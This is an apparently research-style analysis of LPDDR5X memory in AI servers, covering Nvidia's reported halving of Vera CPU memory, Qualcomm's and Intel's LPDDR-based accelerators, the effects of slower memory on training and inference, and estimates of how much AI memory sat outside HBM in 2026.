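Vera's maximum of 1.5 TB soon became hard to supply. On 4 June, SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia would use 96 GB modules instead of 192 GB ones in its next AI servers, according to the newsletter article *why nvidia halved the middle memory* (Nutty, 2026). The trade publication The Elec and the market research firm TrendForce reported the same within days. Neither Nvidia nor the memory makers had confirmed the change when Nutty wrote in mid-June.

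TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration, Highlighting Persistent LPDRAM Supply Constraints* (2026) attributes the cut to the memory makers' early production plans for 2027. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had set aside only enough low-power DRAM to meet about 60% of Nvidia's estimated needs and had little room to add more.

An example shows why halving the memory helps. Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 100 Vera CPUs with 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X each, but can get only 90 TB, which is 60% of the 150 TB it needs. That is enough for only 60 CPUs. With 0.75 TB each, the same 90 TB is enough for 120, so Nvidia could deliver all the superchips it had planned and have memory left for more CPU racks.

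Some investors at first took the cut as a sign that demand for AI memory was weakening. They sold shares in memory companies and, according to Nutty, bought them back a few days later. TrendForce disagrees that demand is weakening, because Nvidia intends to ship more modules in total, each with less memory. Nvidia is also pushing sales of standalone Vera systems, which need LPDDR5X but no HBM, and other chip designers are considering low-power DRAM for their own AI hardware.

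Cuts to other kinds of memory support this reading. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that cloud companies and server makers reduced the capacity of the DDR5 modules in their servers in the first half of 2026. Nvidia also began to consider smaller HBM stacks for Rubin Ultra, the GPU after Rubin, partly because memory makers will have too few wafers for HBM in 2027. A loss of interest in LPDDR5X would not explain these changes. Still, the 60% figure is an estimate based on preliminary plans, so the true shortfall could be larger or smaller.

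Cost gave Nvidia another reason. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halves Vera Rubin SOCAMM Capacity as Memory Costs Near 29%* (2026), a July news item, reports estimates by the brokerage GF Securities for the LPDDR5X in one NVL72 rack. The module size in the last row of the table below would give a quarter of the original capacity.

| Module size | LPDDR5X per CPU | LPDDR5X per rack | Estimated cost per rack |
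|---|---|---|---|
| 192 GB | 1,536 GB | about 55 TB | about $1.2 million |
| 96 GB | 768 GB | about 28 TB | about $586,000 |
| 48 GB | 384 GB | about 14 TB | about $293,000 |

(The first row has 55 TB where Nvidia has 54 because Nvidia rounds each CPU's memory down to 1.5 TB.)

All three estimates are based on an assumed price of about $21 per gigabyte. At that price, halving the LPDDR5X would save about $600,000 per rack and leave the HBM4 at 20.7 TB.

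According to the same news item, memory would make up about 29% of the $2.1 million that Nvidia spends on a rack's parts without the cut; Nvidia prefers 20%. The 29% is hard to reconcile with the original $1.2 million of LPDDR5X, which would be 57% of $2.1 million even before adding any HBM. The reduced $586,000 would be 28%, so the 29% may describe the LPDDR5X in a rack that already has the smaller modules. The saving per rack does not depend on this percentage.

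High prices and short supply are compatible explanations, since the shortage is a large part of why LPDDR5X became so expensive.

### What the smaller modules change

With 768 GB, a Vera CPU still has 60% more memory than the largest Grace. Its bandwidth should stay at about 1.2 TB/s, since lower-capacity modules can have as many data pins.

The loss matters most for jobs that need a lot of memory capacity. At 12 bytes per parameter, 1,536 GB can hold the optimizer states of a model with up to 128 billion parameters, but 768 GB lowers that limit to 64 billion. A server that keeps the KV caches of paused conversations in LPDDR5X could also store only about half as many.

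A rack with 96 GB modules would still contain more LPDDR5X (28 TB) than HBM (20.7 TB). Only the quarter-size option would give the rack less LPDDR5X than HBM.

The owner of a rack could also undo the cut later. An NVL72 has 36 × 8 = 288 module positions. Replacing 96 GB modules with 192 GB ones would add about 28 TB without changing the GPUs, and the 256 GB modules that Micron has sampled would bring the total to about 74 TB. This assumes the owner can buy the modules and Nvidia's system software accepts them. If inspectors recorded a rack's LPDDR5X only on delivery, their figure could end up far too low.

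### Deliveries and suppliers at the end of 2026

Nvidia planned to begin production shipments of Vera Rubin in the autumn of 2026, and by late November its product page listed the NVL72 as available. Nvidia says CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius already have racks running.

It is less certain how much LPDDR5X those racks contain. The shortage behind the cut concerns 2027, and SK hynix and Micron had been making 192 GB modules for Vera Rubin since the spring, so early racks may have the full 54 TB. But Nvidia's own documents contain hints of the smaller configuration:

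- The June datasheet lists "54 TB" for the NVL72, while the current page has "up to 54 TB".
- The 200 TB that Nvidia recommends for a CPU rack comes to about 780 GB per CPU.
- The NVL4 has two Vera CPUs but only 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X, or about 750 GB per CPU.

A reasonable range for an NVL72 at the end of 2026 is therefore 28 to 54 TB of LPDDR5X, and racks built in 2027 will probably be near the lower end.

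The uncertainty about LPDDR5X capacity becomes large when a customer buys hundreds of racks. In Japan, Nvidia and a company called Noetra plan a data centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs and 13,750 Vera CPUs. The CPUs could have about 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) or about 21 petabytes of LPDDR5X, depending on the modules. The GPUs would have about 7.9 petabytes of HBM in either case.

Memory makers are trying to produce more. SK hynix announced a long-term supply agreement with Nvidia in June, and the growing circuit-board orders Wang described suggest that its module production was rising.

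DIGITIMES and the technology site Wccftech report that Nvidia has found a fourth LPDDR5X supplier, the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya Technology. In *NVIDIA Taps Taiwanese Nanya Technology's LPDDR5X Memory For Vera Rubin Platform*, Mujtaba cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN that the chip manufacturer TSMC helped local companies meet the requirements for AI servers. Nanya is not among the three companies that Mujtaba lists as able to make HBM4. Some of the LPDDR5X in AI servers may therefore come from factories that inspectors monitoring only HBM would have no reason to visit.

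Neither source gives a volume for Nanya, and its arrival has not ended the shortage. In August, TrendForce reported that Nvidia still expected LPDDR5X to be scarce through 2027. AMD plans to launch its own server CPU for SOCAMM2 modules that year.

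## 2025 and 2026: accelerators that use LPDDR as their main memory

In Nvidia's AI servers, LPDDR5X is attached to the CPU, and the GPU still mainly uses HBM. A few accelerators have no HBM and use LPDDR as their main memory, so an HBM-only count would leave them out. The main ones come from Qualcomm and Intel, which sell them for inference.

### Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250

Qualcomm has sold an accelerator of this kind, the Cloud AI 100 Ultra, for several years. The card has 128 GB of LPDDR4X, an older version of LPDDR, with a bandwidth of 548 GB/s. It performs up to 288 trillion 16-bit calculations per second (288 TFLOP/s).

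In October 2025, Qualcomm (2025) announced two much larger successors, the AI200 and the AI250. An AI200 card has 768 GB of LPDDR5X, almost three times as much memory as the HBM on one of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. A rack contains 56 cards. The product page, Qualcomm's *AI200*, lists 43 TB of memory and 414 TB/s of bandwidth for the rack, which works out to

414 ÷ 56 ≈ 7.4 TB/s per card

This is a surprisingly high figure for LPDDR5X, close to the 8 TB/s that Nvidia's B200 gets from HBM. It is plausible, though. Micron's smaller LPDDR5X package holds 8 GB and delivers 76.8 GB/s, and 96 of those packages would almost exactly match Qualcomm's numbers:

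capacity = 96 × 8 = 768 GB

bandwidth = 96 × 76.8 = 7,373 GB/s

Such a card would need 6,144 data pins, so Qualcomm probably splits the memory among several processors. The rack is rated at 140 kilowatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per card, which also suggests that each card has more than one processor. Qualcomm does not describe the layout, and its product pages do not list the AI200's computing speed.

Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale* also lists a lower capacity, 38.6 TB per rack instead of 43 TB. This figure may exclude memory reserved for error correction, but Qualcomm doesn't explain the difference.

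Qualcomm planned to make the AI200 commercially available in 2026. In mid-November, it announced that selected customers could evaluate the AI200 through Cirrascale, a cloud company, and then move to regular use. TechInformed reports that the Saudi company HUMAIN plans to install up to 200 megawatts of AI200 and AI250 racks, starting in 2026. If all of that power went to AI200 racks, it would supply about 1,400 of them, containing about 60 petabytes of LPDDR5X in total.

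The AI250 is harder to classify. It has the same 768 GB per card, but Qualcomm bonds the memory and processor dies in a stack, a design it calls High Bandwidth Compute (HBC). The stack handles calculations that read a lot of data and do little arithmetic on it, and the main chip handles the rest.

Qualcomm's *AI250* gives an "effective" bandwidth of 133 TB/s per card, 18 times that of the AI200. The 133 TB/s figure includes data that never leaves the stack, so it is not directly comparable with the bandwidth of HBM, which has to send all its data to the processor.

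The same page mentions "over 6 TB of HBC memory per server". Eight cards with 768 GB each have a total of 6.1 TB, so the stacks apparently hold all of each card's main memory. That makes the AI250 more like an HBM product than the AI200 is, and whether it counts under a treaty would depend on exactly how the treaty defines HBM.

According to Qualcomm (2026), customers should receive samples of the AI250 in mid-2027 and of the next model, the AI300, in 2028. The AI300 should have three times the AI250's effective bandwidth.

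### Intel's Crescent Island

Intel's product has lower specifications and a simpler design. Intel developed it under the code name Crescent Island and renamed it the GPU D-series in October 2026. It is an air-cooled card with a 350-watt power limit that fits an ordinary PCIe slot. Intel lists up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, 1.5 TB/s of bandwidth and 1.3 PFLOP/s of computing speed with 8-bit numbers.

Killian (2026), in *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast*, reports that the D-270 model has a 1,280-bit connection to its memory. At the full speed of LPDDR5X, that gives

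1,280 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 1,536 GB/s

Intel's own card has only 160 GB, but other manufacturers can build versions with up to 480 GB, according to *Crescent Island*, a presentation by two of Intel's chip architects (Mohan and Jiang, 2026). Twenty 64-pin packages would fill the memory connection, with 8 GB each for the 160 GB card and 24 GB each for the 480 GB version. Using the larger packages would triple the memory without changing the bandwidth.

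Intel also addressed cloud companies' worries about reliability. ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU* (2026) lists error correction, a way to stop using faulty regions of memory while the card runs, and permanent repairs inside the memory packages. Intel has not published failure rates.

Intel had not yet released the card when it announced the final specifications on 12 October. TweakTown expects customers to receive samples in the second half of 2026 and the full launch in 2027.

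The table compares these products. Computing speeds for numbers of different bit lengths are not directly comparable, because chips usually work about twice as fast with numbers that have half as many bits.

| Accelerator | Memory per card | Bandwidth per card | Computing speed | Maker's stated purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 128 GB LPDDR4X | 0.55 TB/s | 288 TFLOP/s (16-bit) | Inference | Current product |
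| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB LPDDR5X | about 7.4 TB/s | not listed | Inference | Selected customers can evaluate it |
| Qualcomm AI250 | 768 GB in HBC stacks | 133 TB/s "effective" | not listed | Inference | Samples expected in mid-2027 |
| Intel GPU D-series | 160 to 480 GB LPDDR5X | 1.5 TB/s | 1,300 TFLOP/s (8-bit) | Inference | Announced; full launch expected in 2027 |

### Why Qualcomm and Intel chose LPDDR

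Qualcomm says in its 2025 announcement that it uses LPDDR in the AI200 for "higher memory capacity and lower cost". It also objects to the expensive packaging that HBM, unlike LPDDR, needs.

The simpler packaging also means Intel can sell the same processor to several card makers and let each choose the memory capacity. With HBM, the chip designer has to fix the capacity when the stacks and the processor go into one package.

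The size of the capacity advantage depends on the competitor. Wccftech compares the 480 GB on Intel's largest card with 288 GB on Nvidia's Rubin and 432 GB on AMD's MI450X, both of which use HBM4. Intel's card has only 11% more memory than AMD's GPU, and the 160 GB version has far less than either competitor. Qualcomm's AI200 has 78% more than the AMD chip.

The cost argument for LPDDR was stronger when the companies designed these products, before the price gap between HBM and conventional DRAM nearly closed. At the $21 per gigabyte that GF Securities assumed for Nvidia's modules, 480 GB of LPDDR5X would cost about $10,000. LPDDR may become much cheaper than HBM again if HBM prices rise in 2027, as TrendForce expects.

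Supply is another reason. NAND Research's *Qualcomm’s Dragonfly Data Center Portfolio* (2026) describes avoiding the "constrained and expensive HBM supply chain" as an advantage for Qualcomm. (NAND Research does paid work for technology companies, possibly including Qualcomm.) Companies that buy less HBM than Nvidia may also find it hard to get enough.

However, LPDDR5X is now scarce too. TrendForce forecasts that AI servers could become the largest market for low-power DRAM between 2028 and 2030, ahead of smartphones. Companies that build new accelerators with LPDDR5X avoid competing for HBM but must compete for LPDDR5X instead.

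HBM uses less energy per bit than LPDDR, so low power is a less convincing reason to choose LPDDR than the name suggests. By Ma and Patterson's figures, delivering the AI200's 7.4 TB/s would take about 410 watts with LPDDR5 and about 180 watts with HBM4.

### How slower memory affects training

Whether slower memory delays a calculation depends on its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it reads from or writes to memory. The processor has to wait for data if the intensity is too low, but once it is high enough, the processor is the bottleneck and faster memory would not help.

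Most of the work in training consists of large matrix multiplications. Suppose a layer has a width of d, so that its weights form a grid of d × d numbers, and the chip runs a batch of B tokens through it. With 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each:

1. The chip multiplies and adds once per weight for each token, which makes 2Bd² operations.
2. It reads d² weights and Bd input numbers, and writes Bd output numbers. That is 2(d² + 2Bd) bytes.
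3. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives

arithmetic intensity = Bd ÷ (d + 2B)

Now take a chip that does 1,000 TFLOP/s. With 1.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, it needs 1,000 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 833 operations per byte to stay fully busy. With 8 TB/s, typical of recent HBM, it needs only 125. Solving the formula for B shows how many tokens that takes, where I is the intensity the chip needs:

B = I × d ÷ (d − 2I)

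For a layer 8,192 numbers wide, the chip with slower memory needs about 1,050 tokens and the one with faster memory needs about 130. Both counts are easy to reach in training, where a single document can be several thousand tokens long and a full batch may have a million.

Narrow layers are more of a problem, because the intensity never exceeds d ÷ 2, however large the batch is. A layer 1,024 numbers wide therefore cannot get above 512 operations per byte, so the chip with slower memory would always have to wait for data, unless its software combined several operations without going back to memory.

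Intel's card compares well by this measure. With 8-bit numbers, it needs about 870 operations per byte. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products* gives a theoretical peak of 17.5 PFLOP/s for a Rubin GPU, which has 19.2 TB/s of HBM bandwidth and so needs about 910. In a layer 8,192 numbers wide, either chip needs a batch of roughly 500 tokens to keep its processor fully busy. Intel's memory and processor are both much slower than Nvidia's, by about the same factor. The main drawback of using LPDDR here is that a developer needs about 13 of Intel's cards to match one Rubin GPU.

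Other parts of training have low arithmetic intensity even with a large batch. Normalization, which rescales numbers between calculations, reads and writes every number but does only a few operations on each. Attention, in which the model compares each token with the others, can also create a lot of memory traffic. A simple program writes the comparison scores to memory, reads them back to convert them into proportions, then writes the proportions and reads them again for the next calculation.

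The table shows the estimated time per token, in microseconds (millionths of a second), for the forward pass through one complete layer of a language model, with about 12d² weights in several matrices. The estimates are for the same 1,000 TFLOP/s chip, with a width of 8,192, 64 attention heads and sequences of 8,192 tokens.

| Work per token | 1.2 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications with the weights | 1.6 | 1.6 |
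| Two normalizations | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Traffic for attention scores, with a simple program | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Normalization leaves most of the processor idle, but this matters little because it takes so little time. Attention can take much longer. With simple software, the chip with slower memory spends twice as long moving attention scores as it does on all the matrix multiplications. Modern attention programs avoid most of this traffic by working on small blocks that stay in the processor's own memory, so good software matters more on chips that use LPDDR.

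The optimizer also has low arithmetic intensity, but it adds little time. For a model with 20 billion parameters, it reads 12 bytes per parameter and writes 12 back, which moves 480 GB in total. This takes 0.4 seconds at 1.2 TB/s and 0.06 seconds at 8 TB/s. The rest of a step with a million tokens would take about 300 seconds on one such chip if the chip ran at 40% of its peak speed, so the slower memory would lengthen the step by about 0.1%.

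### How slower memory affects text generation

Slower memory is a much bigger disadvantage when a model generates text for one user, because the chip must reread the weights for every token. The table shows the minimum time for a model with 70 GB of weights, such as one with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each.

| Chip or card | Bandwidth | Time per token | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
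| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 0.55 TB/s | 128 ms | 8 |
| Example chip with slower memory | 1.2 TB/s | 58 ms | 17 |
| Intel GPU D-series | 1.5 TB/s | 47 ms | 21 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | 7.4 TB/s | 9.5 ms | 106 |
| Example chip with faster memory | 8 TB/s | 9 ms | 114 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 19.2 TB/s | 3.6 ms | 274 |

The AI200 does almost as well as the example chip with 8 TB/s, provided its software spreads the weights evenly over the card's memory. A designer can therefore make LPDDR fast by using enough packages in parallel, but this requires a large card with thousands of connections.

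Serving many users at once lets the chip read the weights once for all of them, but it doesn't solve the problem. The example chip with slower memory would need about 1,050 users to keep its processor busy. With Llama 3 70B and 4,000 tokens of text per user, their KV caches would take about 1.4 TB at 16 bits per number. That is almost three times the capacity of Intel's largest card, and reading them would take more than a second per token.

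Intel argues that newer models need more memory capacity but less bandwidth. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, it compared Llama 2 70B with Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Kimi's weights take up about seven times as much memory, but the chip reads a quarter as many bytes for each token. These ratios are consistent with 16-bit weights for Llama and 8-bit weights for Kimi, so about half of the drop in traffic comes from using fewer bits per weight. The trend still favours LPDDR, especially when there are few users.

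Intel also suggests speculative decoding, in which a fast program guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Intel reports that mixture-of-experts models produced 2.9 to 4.9 tokens per pass with eight guesses. In principle, this could raise the example chip's speed from 17 tokens per second to between 50 and 84. The real gain would be smaller, because making the guesses takes time and checking several tokens at once makes a mixture-of-experts model read more of its weights. Chips with HBM can also use speculative decoding, so it narrows the gap only where HBM chips are already faster than users need.

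LPDDR suits prefill better than generation, because a prompt of a thousand tokens or more can keep the processor busy. ServeTheHome wonders whether Intel intends the card mainly for prefill, with other chips generating the answer.

### Limits from the links between chips

A developer can make up for slow memory by using more cards, but the cards then have to exchange data. Intel connects its cards through PCIe 5.0, which carries about 64 GB/s in each direction. Qualcomm uses PCIe 6.0 within a rack, which is twice as fast with the same number of lanes. Nvidia's NVLink carries 900 GB/s in each direction for every Blackwell GPU.

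The effect on training depends on how the developer divides the work. In the simplest arrangement, each chip has a full copy of the model and processes different text, and the chips average their gradients at the end of each step. On eight of the 1,000 TFLOP/s chips with 480 GB of memory each, a model with 20 billion parameters needs 320 GB per chip at 16 bytes per parameter, which leaves 160 GB for activations.

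When the eight chips average their gradients in the usual way, each chip sends 2 × 7 ÷ 8 = 1.75 times the size of the gradients. The gradients take up 40 GB, so each chip sends 70 GB, which takes 1.1 seconds over PCIe 5.0. Computing a million-token step takes the eight chips about 38 seconds, so the slow links add about 3% to the step time.

Larger models do not fit on one card. If the developer splits every layer across the eight chips, the chips have to combine their results twice per layer in the forward pass alone. In a model with a width of 8,192, each chip sends about 57 kilobytes per token for each layer. That takes 0.9 microseconds over PCIe 5.0, while the chip's share of the matrix multiplications takes 0.2 microseconds, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. Over NVLink, the same transfer takes 0.06 microseconds.

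The developer can instead give each chip a group of complete layers, so data crosses a link only between groups. Each transfer then takes about 0.26 microseconds per token, compared with 16 microseconds of computing if each chip has ten layers. This works well with slow links, although some chips are idle at the start and end of each batch while the data passes through the groups.

Splitting layers is more practical for generating text, because each exchange involves only a few tokens. Eight Intel cards could together read 70 GB of weights in about 6 milliseconds. An 80-layer model would need 160 exchanges per token, which would add 1.6 milliseconds if each took 10 microseconds. The eight cards would then generate text faster than one B200, which has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but only about half as fast as one Rubin GPU.

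### Evidence on training without HBM

No training run on these Qualcomm or Intel cards appears to have been published with a stated model size and measured efficiency. The estimates above show that the memory would allow such training, but they rely on the untested assumption that these chips reach 40% of their peak speed.

At that efficiency, the eight example chips would take about six months to train the 20-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. Eight Intel cards would need about nine months if they work half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Nothing in these calculations requires HBM, but training a much larger model in a reasonable time would take thousands of cards and good links between them.

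Software could be a bigger obstacle than memory to training on Qualcomm's cards. Qualcomm offers tools for running "already trained AI models", and training on an AI200 would also require software for the backward pass and the optimizer. Intel's card looks easier to adapt. It supports the 16-bit number formats common in training, and Intel's software for it includes oneCCL, a library for exchanging data between GPUs.

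Nvidia sells the DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 GB of LPDDR5X and no HBM, and advertises it for inference and for fine-tuning models with up to 70 billion parameters. Training all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take 1,120 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, so the machine cannot do that on its own. Developers can instead compress the original weights to 4 bits each, so that they fit in 35 GB, and train only a small set of additional weights. Fine-tuning without HBM is therefore already a commercial use of LPDDR5X, but it is far less demanding than training a large model from scratch.

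## How much AI memory sat outside HBM at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, between 45% and 72% of the memory capacity in Nvidia's NVL72 racks was outside HBM, but that memory provided only about 3% of the racks' memory bandwidth. Across the industry, AI servers probably used about half as many gigabytes of LPDDR as of HBM that year. The industry figure is much less certain because it depends on analysts' forecasts rather than product specifications.

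### Shares in six systems

The table covers the HBM beside the GPUs and the DRAM attached to the CPUs.

| System | HBM capacity | Other DRAM capacity | Share outside HBM by capacity | Share outside HBM by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H200 GPUs | 1.1 TB | about 2 TB DDR5 | 64% | 2% |
| GB200 NVL72 | 13.8 TB | up to 17.3 TB LPDDR5X | 56% | 2 to 3% |
| GB300 NVL72 | 20.7 TB | up to 17.3 TB LPDDR5X | 45% | 2 to 3% |
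| Vera Rubin NVL72, as announced | 20.7 TB | 54 TB LPDDR5X | 72% | 3% |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, after the cut | 20.7 TB | about 28 TB LPDDR5X | 57% | 3% |
| Vera CPU Rack | none | 200 to 400 TB LPDDR5X | 100% | 100% |

For the Vera Rubin NVL72 as announced, the share of capacity outside HBM is

54 ÷ (54 + 20.7) = 72%

The rack's 36 CPUs can each read their memory at 1.2 TB/s, or about 43 TB/s in total. NVIDIA now lists 1,400 TB/s for the HBM, so the share of bandwidth is

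43 ÷ (43 + 1,400) = 3%

CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Nvidia originally promised roughly 1,600 TB/s. LPDDR5X's share of bandwidth would be 2.6% at that figure. Halving the LPDDR5X capacity should not change this share.

The two shares differ so much because HBM delivers far more data per second for each gigabyte it holds. Reading all of the rack's HBM would take about 15 milliseconds, while reading the 54 TB of LPDDR5X would take 1.3 seconds. The capacity share is the better guide for data the GPUs use only occasionally, and the bandwidth share is better for weights they reread for every token.

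For the GB200 and GB300 racks, the table assumes 8 TB/s of HBM bandwidth per GPU, or 576 TB/s per rack. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical comparison of the racks, supports this figure. It lists Vera Rubin's HBM bandwidth as 2.74 times that of a GB300 rack, and 2.74 times 576 TB/s is about 1,580 TB/s, Nvidia's earlier specification for Vera Rubin. The range is 2 to 3% because Grace CPUs run their LPDDR5X at different speeds.

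### Ordinary GPU servers already had a large second pool

Older AI servers also had large amounts of memory outside HBM. DS투자증권's *Higher, Better, More!* (2026), a South Korean brokerage report, puts the total memory for 72 H200 GPUs at 28.2 TB. Those GPUs would fill nine ordinary eight-GPU servers, with about 3.1 TB each. The H200s in each server have 1.1 TB of HBM, which leaves 2 TB for the CPUs. The same calculation for the earlier H100 also gives 2 TB of CPU memory but only 0.64 TB of HBM, so 76% of that server's memory is outside HBM.

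The 2% bandwidth share for the H200 server assumes two CPUs with eight channels of DDR5 each. The DDR5 would provide about 0.7 TB/s in total, based on the figure Nvidia used when it designed Grace, compared with 38.4 TB/s from the HBM.

Nvidia's move to LPDDR5X therefore did not at first increase the amount of CPU memory per GPU. The share of memory outside HBM fell from the H100 server to the GB300 rack, because HBM per GPU grew while CPU memory per GPU stayed at about 250 GB. However, the speed at which the GPU could access CPU memory did change. The next table assumes that all the GPUs read from CPU memory at once and that the link is the only limit.

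| System | CPU memory per GPU | Link speed per GPU, one direction | Time to read that memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H200 GPUs | 250 GB | 64 GB/s | 3.9 s |
| GB300 NVL72 | 240 GB | 225 GB/s | 1.1 s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, as announced | 750 GB | 450 GB/s | 1.7 s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, after the cut | 384 GB | 450 GB/s | 0.9 s |

A GPU in a Vera Rubin rack can thus access its CPU memory seven times as fast as an H200 in an ordinary server. Even after the cut, it has about 50% more CPU memory than the H200.

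CPU memory per GPU will probably keep growing, because AI agents give CPUs more work. TrendForce describes a shift from one CPU for every eight GPUs towards one for every four or fewer, and TechInsights a shift from one for every four towards equal numbers. In *System Memory is No Longer an Afterthought in AI Server Design* (2026), TechInsights also expects inference servers to have more DDR memory relative to HBM as texts get longer and more users work at once.

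### From one rack to a data centre

Nvidia's product page also describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs. It would have 12 petabytes (PB) of HBM4 and up to 30 PB of LPDDR5X, so about 71% of the capacity would be outside HBM. With the smaller modules, it would have about 15 PB of LPDDR5X, or 56% of the total. The LPDDR5X attached to the site's 20,000 CPUs would provide about 24 PB/s of bandwidth and the HBM 800 PB/s, so LPDDR5X's share of the bandwidth would again be 3%.

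These figures exclude CPU-only racks. Suppose an operator has 16 NVL72 racks with the reduced memory and adds one CPU rack with the 200 TB that Nvidia recommends. The share of capacity outside HBM rises from 57% to 66%, and the share of bandwidth from 3% to about 4%, while the HBM total stays the same.

The rack figures also omit two smaller kinds of memory. A Vera Rubin NVL72 contains data processing units, which take networking, storage and security work off the CPUs. *메기남 등장* (김 and 김, 2026) reports that these units add 2.3 TB of LPDDR per rack, which would raise the announced system's share from 72% to 73%.

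Nvidia also sells racks of Groq 3 inference chips to work alongside the GPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that each chip has about 500 megabytes of SRAM, which is memory built into the chip instead of separate DRAM dies. These chips hold little data but can read it very quickly, so a data centre with many of them would have much more bandwidth outside HBM than a count of DRAM suggests.

### Gigabytes of LPDDR and HBM in 2026

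김 and 김, analysts at the brokerage Hana Securities, forecast in a May 2026 report that Nvidia's AI servers would need 3.14 billion GB of LPDDR in 2026 and 6.04 billion GB in 2027. 권 (2026) cited these figures in November in *삼성전자, 에이전틱 AI 시대 서버 메모리로 '소캠2' 제시*, a news article about Samsung's modules.

The unit needs checking, because the memory industry often counts in gigabits, and eight gigabits make one gigabyte. The analysts' own assumptions settle the question. They expected 2.736 million Vera CPUs in 2027, with 1,500 GB each:

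2.736 million × 1,500 GB = 4.1 billion GB

Another 1.94 billion GB for Grace CPUs brings the total to 6.04 billion, so the unit is gigabytes.

An HBM total in the same unit takes a few more steps. SemiMedia reports a forecast of $439.9 billion in DRAM revenue for 2026, at an average price of $1.23 per gigabit. TrendForce estimates that HBM makes up about 9% of all DRAM bits in 2026. Together these figures give:

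1. 439.9 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 358 billion gigabits of DRAM
2. 358 ÷ 8 ≈ 45 billion GB of DRAM
3. 45 × 9% ≈ 4.0 billion GB of HBM

Because TrendForce rounds to whole percentages, the HBM total could be between 3.8 and 4.2 billion GB even if the DRAM total is exactly right. For 2027, TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow by 50 to 60%, which would bring them to about 6.0–6.4 billion GB.

By these forecasts, LPDDR made up 44% of the combined total in 2026 and will make up about half in 2027, but the LPDDR forecast is probably too high.

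### An apparent error in the LPDDR forecast

김 and 김 estimate Nvidia's GPU sales from the spending of large technology companies. For 2026, their calculation runs as follows:

1. The companies spend $320 billion on servers. At $70 billion per gigawatt of data centre, that pays for about 4.6 gigawatts.
2. An NVL72 rack uses 120 kilowatts, so 4.6 gigawatts can power about 38,000 racks, with 2.75 million GPUs.
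3. They multiply the 2.75 million GPUs by 4.6 and get 12.58 million.

The last step appears to be a mistake, since the 38,000 racks already use all 4.6 gigawatts. Without that step, the LPDDR forecast falls to about 0.7 billion GB for 2026 and 1.3 billion GB for 2027.

The corrected figures are probably too low. At 288 GB per GPU, 2.75 million GPUs would need 0.8 billion GB of HBM, only a fifth of the year's supply, even though Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips. The calculation also leaves out every buyer except the large technology companies.

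The original 12.58 million GPUs would need 3.6 billion GB, or 90% of all HBM. That leaves too little for everyone else, including cloud companies such as Google that design their own AI chips, which also use HBM. TrendForce expected shipments of those chips to overtake GPU shipments in 2026.

The report by 김 and 김 also contains a more plausible figure. Its charts of LPDDR demand, which draw partly on industry data, put data-centre demand at 2.27 billion GB in 2026 and 4.06 billion GB in 2027. The charts show the AI-server forecast as a separate bar. Without that bar, the 2026 categories already add up to 14.9 billion GB, slightly more than the expected supply of 14.6 billion GB. The data-centre category therefore seems to include AI servers, so adding the two bars would count the same memory twice.

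| Estimate, in billions of GB | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM for all buyers | about 4.0 | 6.0 to 6.4 |
| LPDDR for AI servers, as published | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| LPDDR for all data centres | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| LPDDR for AI servers, without the repeated multiplication | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The make-up of the racks provides another check. If half of the HBM supply in 2026 went into GB300 racks with the maximum LPDDR5X, those racks would contain

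2.0 × 17.3 ÷ 20.7 ≈ 1.7 billion GB of LPDDR5X

A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore about 2 billion GB of LPDDR in AI servers. That is half as much as the HBM, or a third of the two combined. The true figure could be from 0.7 to 3.1 billion GB, or 15% to 44% of the combined total.

LPDDR's share of the combined LPDDR and HBM bandwidth is small across this range. A Grace CPU's LPDDR5X delivers about 1 GB/s per gigabyte of capacity, while the HBM in a GB300 rack delivers about 28 GB/s per gigabyte. At those rates, 2 billion GB of LPDDR would provide about 2% of the combined bandwidth, and even 3.1 billion GB would provide less than 3%.

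### The 2027 forecast and the smaller modules

김 and 김 made their forecast before Nvidia reportedly halved the memory in its Vera Rubin superchips, so they assumed the full 1.5 TB for every Vera CPU. Halving that memory without changing the number of CPUs would lower their 2027 forecast from 6.04 billion GB to about 4 billion GB. But Nvidia wants to use the savings to build more CPUs, so the total may fall by less than that.

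The forecast also depends on how quickly customers switch from Blackwell to Rubin. In the main scenario, Rubin makes up 40% of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027. The LPDDR total falls to 4.6 billion GB if Rubin's share is 20% and rises to 7.4 billion GB if it is 60%.

Reports about Nvidia's orders also point to a lower figure. TrendForce, citing the Korean newspaper Hankyung, reported that Nvidia was about to order 20 billion gigabits of SOCAMM modules, or 2.5 billion GB. The Korea Times (2026) cites a matching estimate by KB Securities, which expected Samsung to supply 10 billion gigabits "next year", about half of Nvidia's demand.

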